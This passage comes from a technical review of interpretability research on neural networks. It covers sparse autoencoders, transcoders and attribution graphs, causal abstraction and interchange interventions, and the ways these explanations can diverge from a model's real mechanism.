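In the second diagram, 32 of the inputs pass through a hidden layer of four numbers. The animal box reads those four numbers, and the colour box reads them along with the other 32 inputs. But the colour scores don't depend on the hidden layer, so the refinement cuts the connection from that layer to the colour box. This removes eight weights and one wire, saving 80 bits, and someone can now explain, without mentioning animals, how the classifier recognises colours.

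Gauderis and colleagues stop at the third diagram, but simplifying it further would give a shorter description by their own measure. Because the classifier is linear, we can multiply the hidden layer and the animal box into a single box with 2 × 32 weights. The outputs stay the same and the description shrinks to 1,136 bits, but the diagram no longer shows the network's actual hidden layer. Like the short formula for the absolute-value network, it has behavioural fidelity without mechanistic faithfulness.

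Gauderis and colleagues require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each part it describes, but those parts belong to the new diagram and may not correspond to anything in the original network. The paper acknowledges this trade-off. Methods that replace one component at a time, such as transcoders, keep the connection to the original network but miss patterns that span several components. Methods that are free to redraw the whole network can find more natural parts but lose that connection.

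Proofs and this worked example support compressive refinement, but it has not been tested on a trained network. The proofs show that a shorter diagram gives a more concise explanation as long as it saves more bits than it adds to the explanation of its parts in human terms. This condition always holds if the coding scheme gives shorter codes to diagrams that are easier to interpret. Whether anyone can write such a scheme is a major open question.

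An exact refinement may also be too large to read. Gauderis and colleagues argue that the diagrams stay manageable, citing a theorem that any efficiently computable function splits into polynomially many parts, each depending on only a few variables. But there can still be billions of parts. They also say that if a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, the absence of a successful refinement will show this. But as with any search for a shorter description, the search may have missed one that exists.

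### Which errors matter

If no exact description is short enough, someone has to decide which errors to allow. Gauderis and colleagues let the user set a tolerance and choose how to measure the difference between the explanation and the network. For example, the user can count only errors on inputs relevant to a task. This is reasonable, but it requires knowing the relevant inputs in advance.

SAEs usually measure reconstruction error by squared distance, which favours preserving whatever varies most. Suppose one number in an activation has a variance of 100, and another is 1 if the network has detected a dangerous request and −1 otherwise. Dropping the second number loses less than 1% of the total variance but all of the information about danger.

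*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) studies this problem using linear readouts, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to predict some quantity. In a two-dimensional example, the original activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstruction changes the first to (1.5, 0), and another changes the second to (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and one active feature per activation. But when the readouts are refitted, each reconstruction changes the predictions for only one coordinate, and a different one in each case. Error and sparsity therefore do not determine which information survives.

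Deshpande also trained SAEs with an additional penalty for changing the predictions of refitted readouts. Under this measure, the penalty for losing a direction levels off once the direction is easy to read, so large variances no longer dominate the total. In our example, with a readout penalty of 0.5, losing the high-variance number is penalized about 2.2 times as heavily as losing the danger signal, instead of 100 times. The high-variance number still takes priority unless the researcher gives the danger signal more weight. In an artificial test where Deshpande specified which information to protect, the new SAEs distorted that information 25% less than ordinary ones, with no observed increase in reconstruction error.

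On GPT-2, with no particular information singled out, the new SAEs reduced the distortion of readouts by an average of 10.6% to 11.4% while matching the reconstruction error of ordinary SAEs. Of the random readouts tested, 67% to 69% were clearly better and 9% to 10% were clearly worse.

Unlike a refitted readout, the later layers of a trained network can't adapt to a distorted activation, so Deshpande also inserted the reconstructions into GPT-2 and ran the rest of the network unchanged. On ordinary text, the new SAEs kept the model's predictions 1% to 3% closer to the original than ordinary SAEs did. But on a task where the model must identify which of two people a sentence refers to, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary SAEs. The new SAEs had lost something the model needed to choose the right name, and the loss didn't show up in reconstruction error, average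 readouts or the test on ordinary text, where they did at least as well as ordinary SAEs.

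## Transcoders: right outputs by a different computation

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how a layer turns one set of activations into the next. Researchers need to know this to follow a computation from input to answer, so they use transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer while using only a few readable features at a time. A transcoder can produce the layer's outputs through steps that the layer doesn't take, in which case it has high behavioural fidelity but low mechanistic faithfulness.

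### How a transcoder imitates a layer

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted to trace how features in one layer activate features in a later one. This is hard with SAEs because of the MLP in between. One SAE feature usually affects many neurons, and each neuron's response depends on the rest of the input, so the connection measured between two features on one input may be different on another.

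A transcoder replaces the whole MLP. It has the same form as an SAE, except that the encoder reads the MLP's input x and the decoder's result, TC(x), is a prediction of the MLP's output. Training minimises the average of

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations.

Each feature reads one direction and writes another, so the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the overlap between the direction it writes and the direction the later feature reads. If the activation is 3 and the overlap is 0.5, the earlier feature adds 1.5 to the later one's input. The activation changes from input to input, but the overlap depends only on the weights, so Dunefsky and colleagues could guess what some features respond to without looking at any text. For one feature in GPT-2, the tokens with the strongest connections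 included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that it responds to Polish and similar surnames. When they inspected features from another model without knowing which method had produced them, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, use a variant called the *cross-layer transcoder*. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*, each of its features reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer l is

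ŷₗ = Σ Wₖ→ₗ aₖ, summed over all layers k up to and including l,

where aₖ is the list of activations of the features that read from layer k.

A cross-layer transcoder shortens explanations because neighbouring layers often strengthen the same feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer.

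### Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model that keeps the original model's attention heads but uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP's output. In a test on an 18-layer research model, using a transcoder with 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The test only included tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

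The 50% figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the 2024 production model that Anthropic studied in most detail. Haiku's 30-million-feature transcoder was less accurate than the research model's, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% rather than 11.5%.

Errors in early layers change the inputs to later features, so they can grow in later layers. To explain a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a *local replacement model*. It uses the original model's attention patterns and adds an *error term* wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the MLP's output. If an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, the error term is 0.8.

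With these corrections, the outputs match the original exactly. This isn't evidence that the transcoder works, since even a useless one would match if corrected in the same way. The error terms are the residual, recorded as numbers without any explanation of where they came from. They are also correct only for the original prompt. If a researcher changes a feature, the error term stays at 0.8 even though the transcoder's error may now be different.

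An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its edges show how much one node contributes to another. A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts. The smaller graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. They then group similar features by hand.

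*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to favour "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. The model seems to work out the answer in two steps while also using a memorised association.

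The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It sometimes fails because the residual is large. When Ameisen and colleagues sent Haiku a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not trace why the model refused. The method can also fail because the graphs take the attention patterns as given. Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the question, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right option.

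### A memorised input

Error terms show how much a transcoder misses, but they don't reveal a wrong mechanism that produces accurate outputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a note on preliminary experiments, shows how easily a transcoder can learn such a mechanism.

The layer in Olah's example computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using the two neurons described at the start of this report:

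yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

In the training data, each xᵢ is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly these two ReLU features for each xᵢ, so it recovers the layer's mechanism.

Olah then added one input that appears again and again, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that adds

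p · ReLU(s(p·x) − b)

to the output, where s and b are constants. This feature detects p and writes out p. The features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they no longer respond to p. The layer itself has no special treatment for p and takes three absolute values as usual.

The extra feature, which memorises p, makes the code sparser because it can process p alone, whereas the layer's own mechanism needs three active features. Suppose the penalty is λ per active feature, which is roughly equivalent to Olah's. Memorising p then lowers the penalty by 2λ each time p appears, or by 0.1λ per input on average if p makes up 5% of the data. This average reduction is proportional to both the sparsity penalty and how often p occurs, which fits Olah's finding that the product of the two determines whether memorising features form.

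Language models memorise some of their training data, and a transcoder should have features for the texts a model has memorised. But a researcher who finds such a feature can't tell from the transcoder's outputs whether the model or the transcoder memorised the text.

### Comparing how the outputs change

The two mechanisms give the same output for p but respond differently when p changes slightly. For simplicity, let s = 1 and b = 2, and suppose that only the memorising feature responds near p. Its activation at p is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, so the output is correctly (1, 1, 1) in the first three places. Now raise the first number to 1.1:

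| Input | Output of the layer | Output of the memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |

Each output of the real layer depends only on its own input, but changing any of the three inputs in the transcoder changes all three outputs.

The *Jacobian* of a layer is the table of these responses, with one entry for the effect of each input on each output. In the first three dimensions, the layer's Jacobian at p has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising feature's Jacobian consists entirely of ones. Olah's remedy is to penalise the squared difference between the two tables,

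‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²,

which is 6 in this example because six entries differ by 1. Computing whole Jacobians for a large model would be very expensive, but comparing the responses to random small changes gives the same penalty on average.

Adding this penalty removed the memorising feature, although the features for the first three numbers were still slightly distorted. Olah notes that a transcoder could also lower the penalty without becoming more faithful. A feature with large weights and a very negative constant is barely active, so it adds little to some sparsity penalties, but it still responds strongly to small changes in its input. Such features could adjust the Jacobian without representing anything the layer does.

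A perfect match may not be desirable either, because concepts in a language model seem to share neurons (*superposition*). If a concept uses ten neurons, activating it also makes the layer slightly sensitive to the other things those neurons represent. Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for the concept and nine small ones that are side effects, and sees no reason for a transcoder to reproduce the small ones.

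This is a good argument for compressed abstraction. It doesn't work for functional recovery, because the side effects are part of what the layer computes and might change an output on some inputs. A researcher would have to show that they are harmless before leaving them out.

Olah distinguishes whether a transcoder is mechanistically faithful from whether it captures the mechanisms in the simplest way, and worries more about faithfulness. People have to work harder to understand a faithful transcoder that is needlessly complicated, but they still learn true things about the model, whereas an unfaithful one can leave them with a clear but mistaken explanation.

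### Jacobians in language models

Comparisons of Jacobians suggest that transcoders for real language models are not very faithful. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that on Anthropic's 18-layer research model, the transcoders' Jacobians became less similar to the real layer's as the transcoders got larger, even though larger transcoders generally predict the outputs better. The researchers say transcoders are structurally limited, because one with 50 active features can respond to at most 50 directions of change in its input, while the layer may respond to many more.

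Their alternative uses a small number of active matrices, each of which can transform many directions at once. It matched the Jacobian better and, on a layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, also had a lower reconstruction error for the same number of parameters. However, each matrix is harder to interpret because it doesn't write a single fixed direction.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined which features account for the match. In 13 published transcoders, they found many features that nearly copy a single neuron of the original MLP, reading from and writing to almost the same directions. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron-copying features alone reached the same figure, while the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05.

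They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting points. Of a million features in one transcoder, about 22,000 had a close match in the other, and almost half of those were copies of neurons. Both transcoders were trained on the same model, so a feature that depends on the transcoder's starting point is doubtful evidence about how the model works.

People usually train transcoders because single neurons respond to many unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the neurons anyway, keeping only the most active ones in each layer and correcting their combined output with a trained matrix. This kept the model's predictions closer to the originals than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions.

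Transcoders still had an advantage for narrow concepts. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents these phrases separately. They measured only responses to very small changes, so their results don't show how well transcoders predict the effects of larger interventions.

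### Two steps rewritten as one

Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in another way, because their features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons:

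- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. All the others are 0. The second layer then computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no second-layer features. Its eight working features were all in the first layer and together formed a lookup table. Four of them each activated only on one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. Transcoders trained separately for each layer recovered the second step.

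Intervening on e shows the difference. For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, both e and g are 1, so i is 1. If we set e to 0 before the second layer uses it, i falls to ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The cross-layer transcoder computes i directly from the inputs, so it predicts that i will stay at 1.

The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is smaller for one feature that writes to several layers than for several separate features. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty on a feature depends on the length of all its output directions joined into one vector. Writing equally strongly to four layers makes this vector √4 = 2 times as long as writing to one, while four separate features would need four vectors. The penalty also levels off for large values, so the extra outputs add even less to it. The same property that merges seven repeated Copenhagen features into one can therefore remove a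 real intermediate step. Ameisen and colleagues noticed this risk in their own example, where the per-layer graph had Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other in turn and the cross-layer graph did not show this.

Some evidence suggests that the same problem occurs in real language models. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer graphs attributed nearly all of the output to features in the first two layers, while per-layer graphs spread it fairly evenly across the model.

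The two methods can also lead to different conclusions about what a model does. When Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT licence, a standard software licence, it predicts "sell" near the end of a list of verbs. The per-layer graph contained features that promote present-tense verbs in general and features that promote forms of "sell", which suggests that the model applies ordinary grammar and adds a memorised correction. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the general verb features, which suggests instead that the model simply looks up the next word.

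The general verb features seem to be real. They responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and to none of 20 comparison prompts. Reversing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. Still, nobody knows the true mechanism, and Olah's example shows that a per-layer transcoder can have features that the model lacks, too. In a preliminary result from two other cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the model.

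### Agreement on familiar inputs

Either account of the Boolean network works for someone who only needs its outputs on those 16 inputs. The choice between accounts matters when people use an explanation to predict what a model will do on new inputs, where two mechanisms that agreed on the earlier inputs may differ.

Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, had already found this with simpler proxies than transcoders. They trained transformers on nested brackets and on computer code, then simplified the models' internal representations, for example by keeping only the few directions in which the activations vary most. The simplified versions agreed with the originals on inputs like those in training but diverged on new kinds of input.

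This can happen because a direction that hardly varies on familiar inputs looks dispensable, even if the model relies on it for unfamiliar ones. In some cases the original model handled the new inputs and the proxy failed, and in others the proxy did better. A proxy that does better is at least as dangerous for safety checks, because it makes the model look more reliable than it is.

### Whether the original model confirms the graphs

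One reply to these criticisms is that a transcoder's computation can't differ much from the model's because the transcoder has to match the output of every layer. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. Two different algorithms can easily produce the same sorted list, but two that also have the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues hope that matching every layer over a broad range of text limits the problem.

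The argument is reasonable for per-layer transcoders, where each prediction starts from the real layer's input activations. It is much weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because matching every intermediate state doesn't establish which state produced which. In the Boolean network, the transcoder matched both layers perfectly but misrepresented how the second layer computed its output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) objects to both kinds because transcoders use functions of a different form from the network's own, which makes it hard to connect an explanation to the weights or to predict behaviour on other data.

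Researchers can answer this objection better by treating an attribution graph as a hypothesis and testing it on the original model. In the Dallas example, weakening the Dallas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, as expected from the graph. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". It probably would not have done so if the Texas features played no part in choosing the capital.

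Tests like this support particular steps in a graph, but they are easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues point out that some direct effects are almost certain, because the experiment adds a feature's output direction to the activations and the next feature reads that direction through fixed weights. The later effects are the informative ones, especially changes in the model's answer. The researchers often had to push features to negative values to change an answer, although setting them to zero should have been enough if the features captured the whole mechanism. They also usually changed whole groups of features and reported the layer where the effect was largest.

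They also removed each feature in turn across 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which. The size of the effects was much harder to predict. When they made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences built up over further layers, and the predicted sizes could become very wrong. Larger transcoders predicted size worse, and direction slightly worse, although they reproduced the original model's outputs better.

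## Matching a network to a simpler algorithm by intervention

The tests of attribution graphs checked a few steps of an explanation at a time. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when all the steps are right. Under this theory, a short algorithm is a true description of a larger system only if the two respond alike when someone changes their internal values. Researchers can apply the theory to the original network without training a replacement model first.

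### Swapping in a value from a second input

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it computes (a + b) + c. This algorithm has one intermediate variable, S = a + b, and the researcher hypothesizes that a particular group of neurons holds S. Comparing outputs can't test this hypothesis, because a network that computes a + (b + c) would give the same outputs.

An *interchange intervention*, which is a form of patching, can. The researcher copies the group's activations from a run on one input, the *source*, into a run on another, the *base*. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7), S changes from 3 to 9, so the output should change from 6 to 12. If the neurons hold something else, the output will be different:

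| What the neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| a | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| a + b + c | 16 |

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The network itself produced the swapped activations, unlike the negative values that researchers gave to transcoder features. But it may never combine these activations this way on an ordinary input.

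The general definition uses an *alignment*. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets it out, an alignment gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons and a map that turns the group's activations into a value of the variable. Some neurons may belong to no variable. Together the maps form a function τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a second function ω translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

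τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

for every permitted intervention i.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that receives two pairs of binary inputs and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both are equal or both are unequal. The algorithm computes whether each pair is equal (E₁ and E₂), and then whether E₁ and E₂ agree. The network's first layer contains ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and two similar neurons for the other pair. The map for E₁ checks whether the first two neurons have the same activation, which happens only when both are zero. It ignores which of two unequal inputs is larger, and the four neurons in the second layer are not assigned to any variable. The algorithm is therefore a compressed abstraction, but its intermediate steps correspond to neuron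 activations in the network.

Networks that learn this task by training spread each variable over many neurons, so researchers first apply an *alignment map* φ, a reversible function that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. They then swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. *Distributed alignment search* trains φ to make the swaps succeed while keeping the network's weights fixed. For the two-pair task, Geiger's group had earlier found no alignment with whole neurons in a trained network, but they did find one after rotating the activations.

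A trained network may also match an algorithm on nearly every input but, for example, treat one unequal pair as equal. Adding a special clause for that pair would make the algorithm an exact abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the algorithm without the clause might still explain more, since it is simpler and lets us describe the exception as a mistake. Functional recovery requires the clause, while compressed abstraction may omit it. Causal abstraction is compatible with either choice.

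### How many explanations pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

The researchers first looked for circuits in the network by running every possible subset of its neurons and connections on its own. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit and kept the assignments that were consistent with its activations. This left an average of 536 assignments per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

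Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its variables. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. In another XOR network, they tried all 56 formulas that fit its depth, and four passed.

Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers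 alone.

The largest of these counts overstate the problem. Two of the interpretations listed for one circuit differ only in how they describe the output neuron. In one, the output is on whenever a neuron P is off, while in the other a second neuron Q must also be on. They disagree only when P and Q are both off, which never happens on the four ordinary inputs. An interchange intervention could create that state, but the circuit search did not use any. Interpretations that place one variable in different locations also need not conflict, since a value that passes through two layers can be swapped at either one.

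The result for algorithms is harder to dismiss. The swaps ruled out 52 of the 56 formulas, but the other four passed without errors. Because the test involved no sampling, more data could not have ruled them out.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several ways to respond. One is to accept many explanations and ask only that each be useful for predicting or controlling the network. Researchers who want a single explanation could prefer the smallest circuit, but in these experiments size did not single one out, and it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different account because it has one more node. They could instead require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify each part it leaves out, or to pass several independent kinds of test. It may also be that no evidence can settle the matter, as with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics,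 which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Language models may behave differently from these tiny networks, but Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why.

### Maps that do the network's work

A more serious problem is that the alignment map φ can be too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible function, then under mild assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer's activations still identify the input and that, at each layer, every possible output can be produced by some setting of the activations.

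The addition example shows why. Suppose the network never computes a + b, but its activations are different for every input. An unrestricted φ can then do the addition itself, by mapping the activations for (4, 5, 7) to coordinates that include S = 9. After the swap, the coordinates contain S = 9 together with whatever else φ encodes about (1, 2, 3). The swap succeeds as long as φ⁻¹ maps this combination to some activations from which the network outputs 12, and by assumption such activations exist.

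The theorem shows only that a suitable φ exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They worked mainly with small networks on a version of the two-pair task, where a non-linear φ reached an interchange intervention accuracy of more than 80% even on networks with random weights. They also tested Pythia, a family of language models with published copies from many stages of training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The algorithm's single variable recorded whether the giver was introduced first or second.

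With an eight-layer non-linear φ, interchange intervention accuracy was close to 100% at every stage of training of a 410-million-parameter model, including at its initial random weights. The model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. Untrained models of the other sizes also matched the algorithm perfectly. The untrained models couldn't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the ability to pick the right name must have come largely from φ.

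With a linear φ, by contrast, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Restricting φ to linear functions therefore seems to make the test informative again, but it assumes that the model stores its variables linearly. Evidence suggests that networks store some variables in other ways, and a linear search would miss those. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity, though they know of no principled way to set that trade-off.

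Description length is one way to explain what went wrong. The map is part of the explanation, because without it nobody can apply the algorithm to the network. Reporting only the very short one-variable algorithm leaves out the eight-layer map, which makes up most of the explanation's length. Researchers who trained classifiers to read information from activations debated the same issue, and some of them measured description length in bits. Sutter and colleagues note that the debate never reached an agreed answer.

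### Which maps should count

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised the same worry earlier in philosophy, arguing that if the definition of running a program is loose enough, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues reply that a system may easily count as running an algorithm, but that explaining the system by that algorithm requires more.

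Their example is a circuit for the two-pair task that computes E₁ and the final answer but never E₂. Since the answer is "alike" exactly when E₁ and E₂ agree, E₁ and the answer together determine E₂. A map that computes E₂ from them turns the circuit into the two-step algorithm, although no part of the circuit holds E₂ as a separate value. The algorithm correctly predicts the effect of every translated intervention, and Geiger and colleagues think that, for a fixed set of inputs, we could hardly ask for more.

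People usually want to know what a system will do on inputs they have not tried. If a child compares shapes and faces by the two-step algorithm, the child should also be able to compare arrows pointing up and down. An alignment supports that prediction only if the system encodes the new inputs in the same internal variables, which is unlikely if the alignment has little to do with how the system works. Geiger and colleagues therefore make generalisation the test of a good explanation.

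In the language-model experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the map φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names. Accuracy was low. The map had learned about particular names, so its near-perfect score held only for sentences with those names. It still generalised to some degree, because the same maps did well on new sentences with familiar names.

Linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly, to which someone adds a neuron that records the gender of the subject. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose it is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", while the direction that controls the verb is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A rotation can create a coordinate halfway between the two:

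u = (gender + number)/√2.

For "man" u is −4/√2, and for "woman" it is 2/√2. Swapping u from the second sentence into the first raises both gender and number by 3. Number goes from −1 to 2, and the model writes "are" after "man". This makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb, although the gender neuron isn't connected to anything.

In this crude example the ordinary outputs would reveal the mistake, because without a swap the model writes "is" in both sentences. But Sutter and colleagues also found such *parasite features* in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A parasite feature needs only one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. They conclude that passing the intervention test is necessary for a feature to be faithful, but not sufficient.

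### Measuring an approximate match

Real networks rarely match a short algorithm exactly, so in 2026 several researchers worked on measuring how good an approximate match is. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) makes a smaller network by keeping some of a layer's neurons and replacing each of the others with a constant or a weighted sum of the ones kept. For example, if a neuron is replaced with the constant 2 and its weight into a neuron in the next layer is 3, one can delete it and add 6 to the receiving neuron's bias. The alignment matches each remaining neuron with itself, which avoids the risk of learning a misleading map.

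To decide which neurons to replace, Asiaee multiplies the variance of each neuron's activation by the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Variance alone is a flawed criterion because doubling a ReLU neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights quadruples the variance without changing the network's function. It is reasonable to expect any explanation of what a network computes to stay the same under such rescaling. When Asiaee rescaled networks in this way over a wide range, selection by variance kept a set of neurons that overlapped with the original set no more than chance would predict, while selection by the new score kept exactly the same neurons every time.

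Asiaee also proved a lower bound on interchange intervention accuracy. Suppose that the network's highest answer score always leads the next one by at least γ, including after swaps. The smaller network can then choose a different answer only if some score is off by at least γ/2, which gives

accuracy ≥ 1 − 4D/γ²,

where D is the average squared error of the scores. With γ = 4 and D = 0.2, the two networks agree at least 95% of the time. Some leads are tiny in practice, so the general bound also subtracts the share of cases with a small lead. It covers only the final answer, and only the inputs and swaps for which D and the leads are known. Asiaee estimated them from samples.

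The reduced network matched the original only modestly. In tests on a small image classifier, with each remaining neuron swapped half the time, the two networks agreed in 86% of tests when the reduced one kept three quarters of the layer's neurons, 68% when it kept half and 48% when it kept a quarter. Task accuracy would not have measured this match well. When Asiaee retrained an image transformer after removing neurons from one layer, every removal method, including random removal, ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy. Making a network smaller also does not by itself produce an explanation that people can read.

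Measurements like these come from a limited number of swaps, and researchers often check the results as they go and stop when the score is good. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), Asiaee addresses both problems. The evaluator first declares a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions. The method then gives an interval for the average score that has a 95% chance of containing the true average throughout the experiment, however often anyone checks. This guarantee makes the interval wider. After 5,000 tests, the simplest version extends 4.6 percentage points either way, compared with 1.9 for a single planned check at the end. A version that adapts to the variation in the scores usually requires far fewer tests.

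How closely two networks match depends heavily on the declared interventions. Asiaee reduced a hidden layer of a digit classifier from 512 neurons to 256 and compared the two networks. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the networks agreed in 99% of cases, and 64 tests were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. When the chance was 50%, they agreed in only 69% of cases. A causal claim therefore has to specify the interventions it covers as well as the inputs.

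Asiaee also certified circuits in GPT-2 for the task of completing a sentence with the right name. On corrupted sentences, a circuit of 13 attention heads restored an average of 97.2% of the model's normal behaviour, and a circuit of three heads restored 96.4%, so both passed the 95% threshold. The certificate is sound for each average, but it doesn't establish whether the other ten heads belong in the explanation. Asiaee states that the method reliably estimates a score but does not show that the score captures the right causal structure.

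In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) respond to the lack of a unique explanation by asking whether two models share an interpretation, whatever it may be. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each model by altering parts that don't contribute to the task, then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or those of the other model. The score, called *congruity*, is 1 if each is more similar equally often, and 0 if the model's own variant is always more similar.

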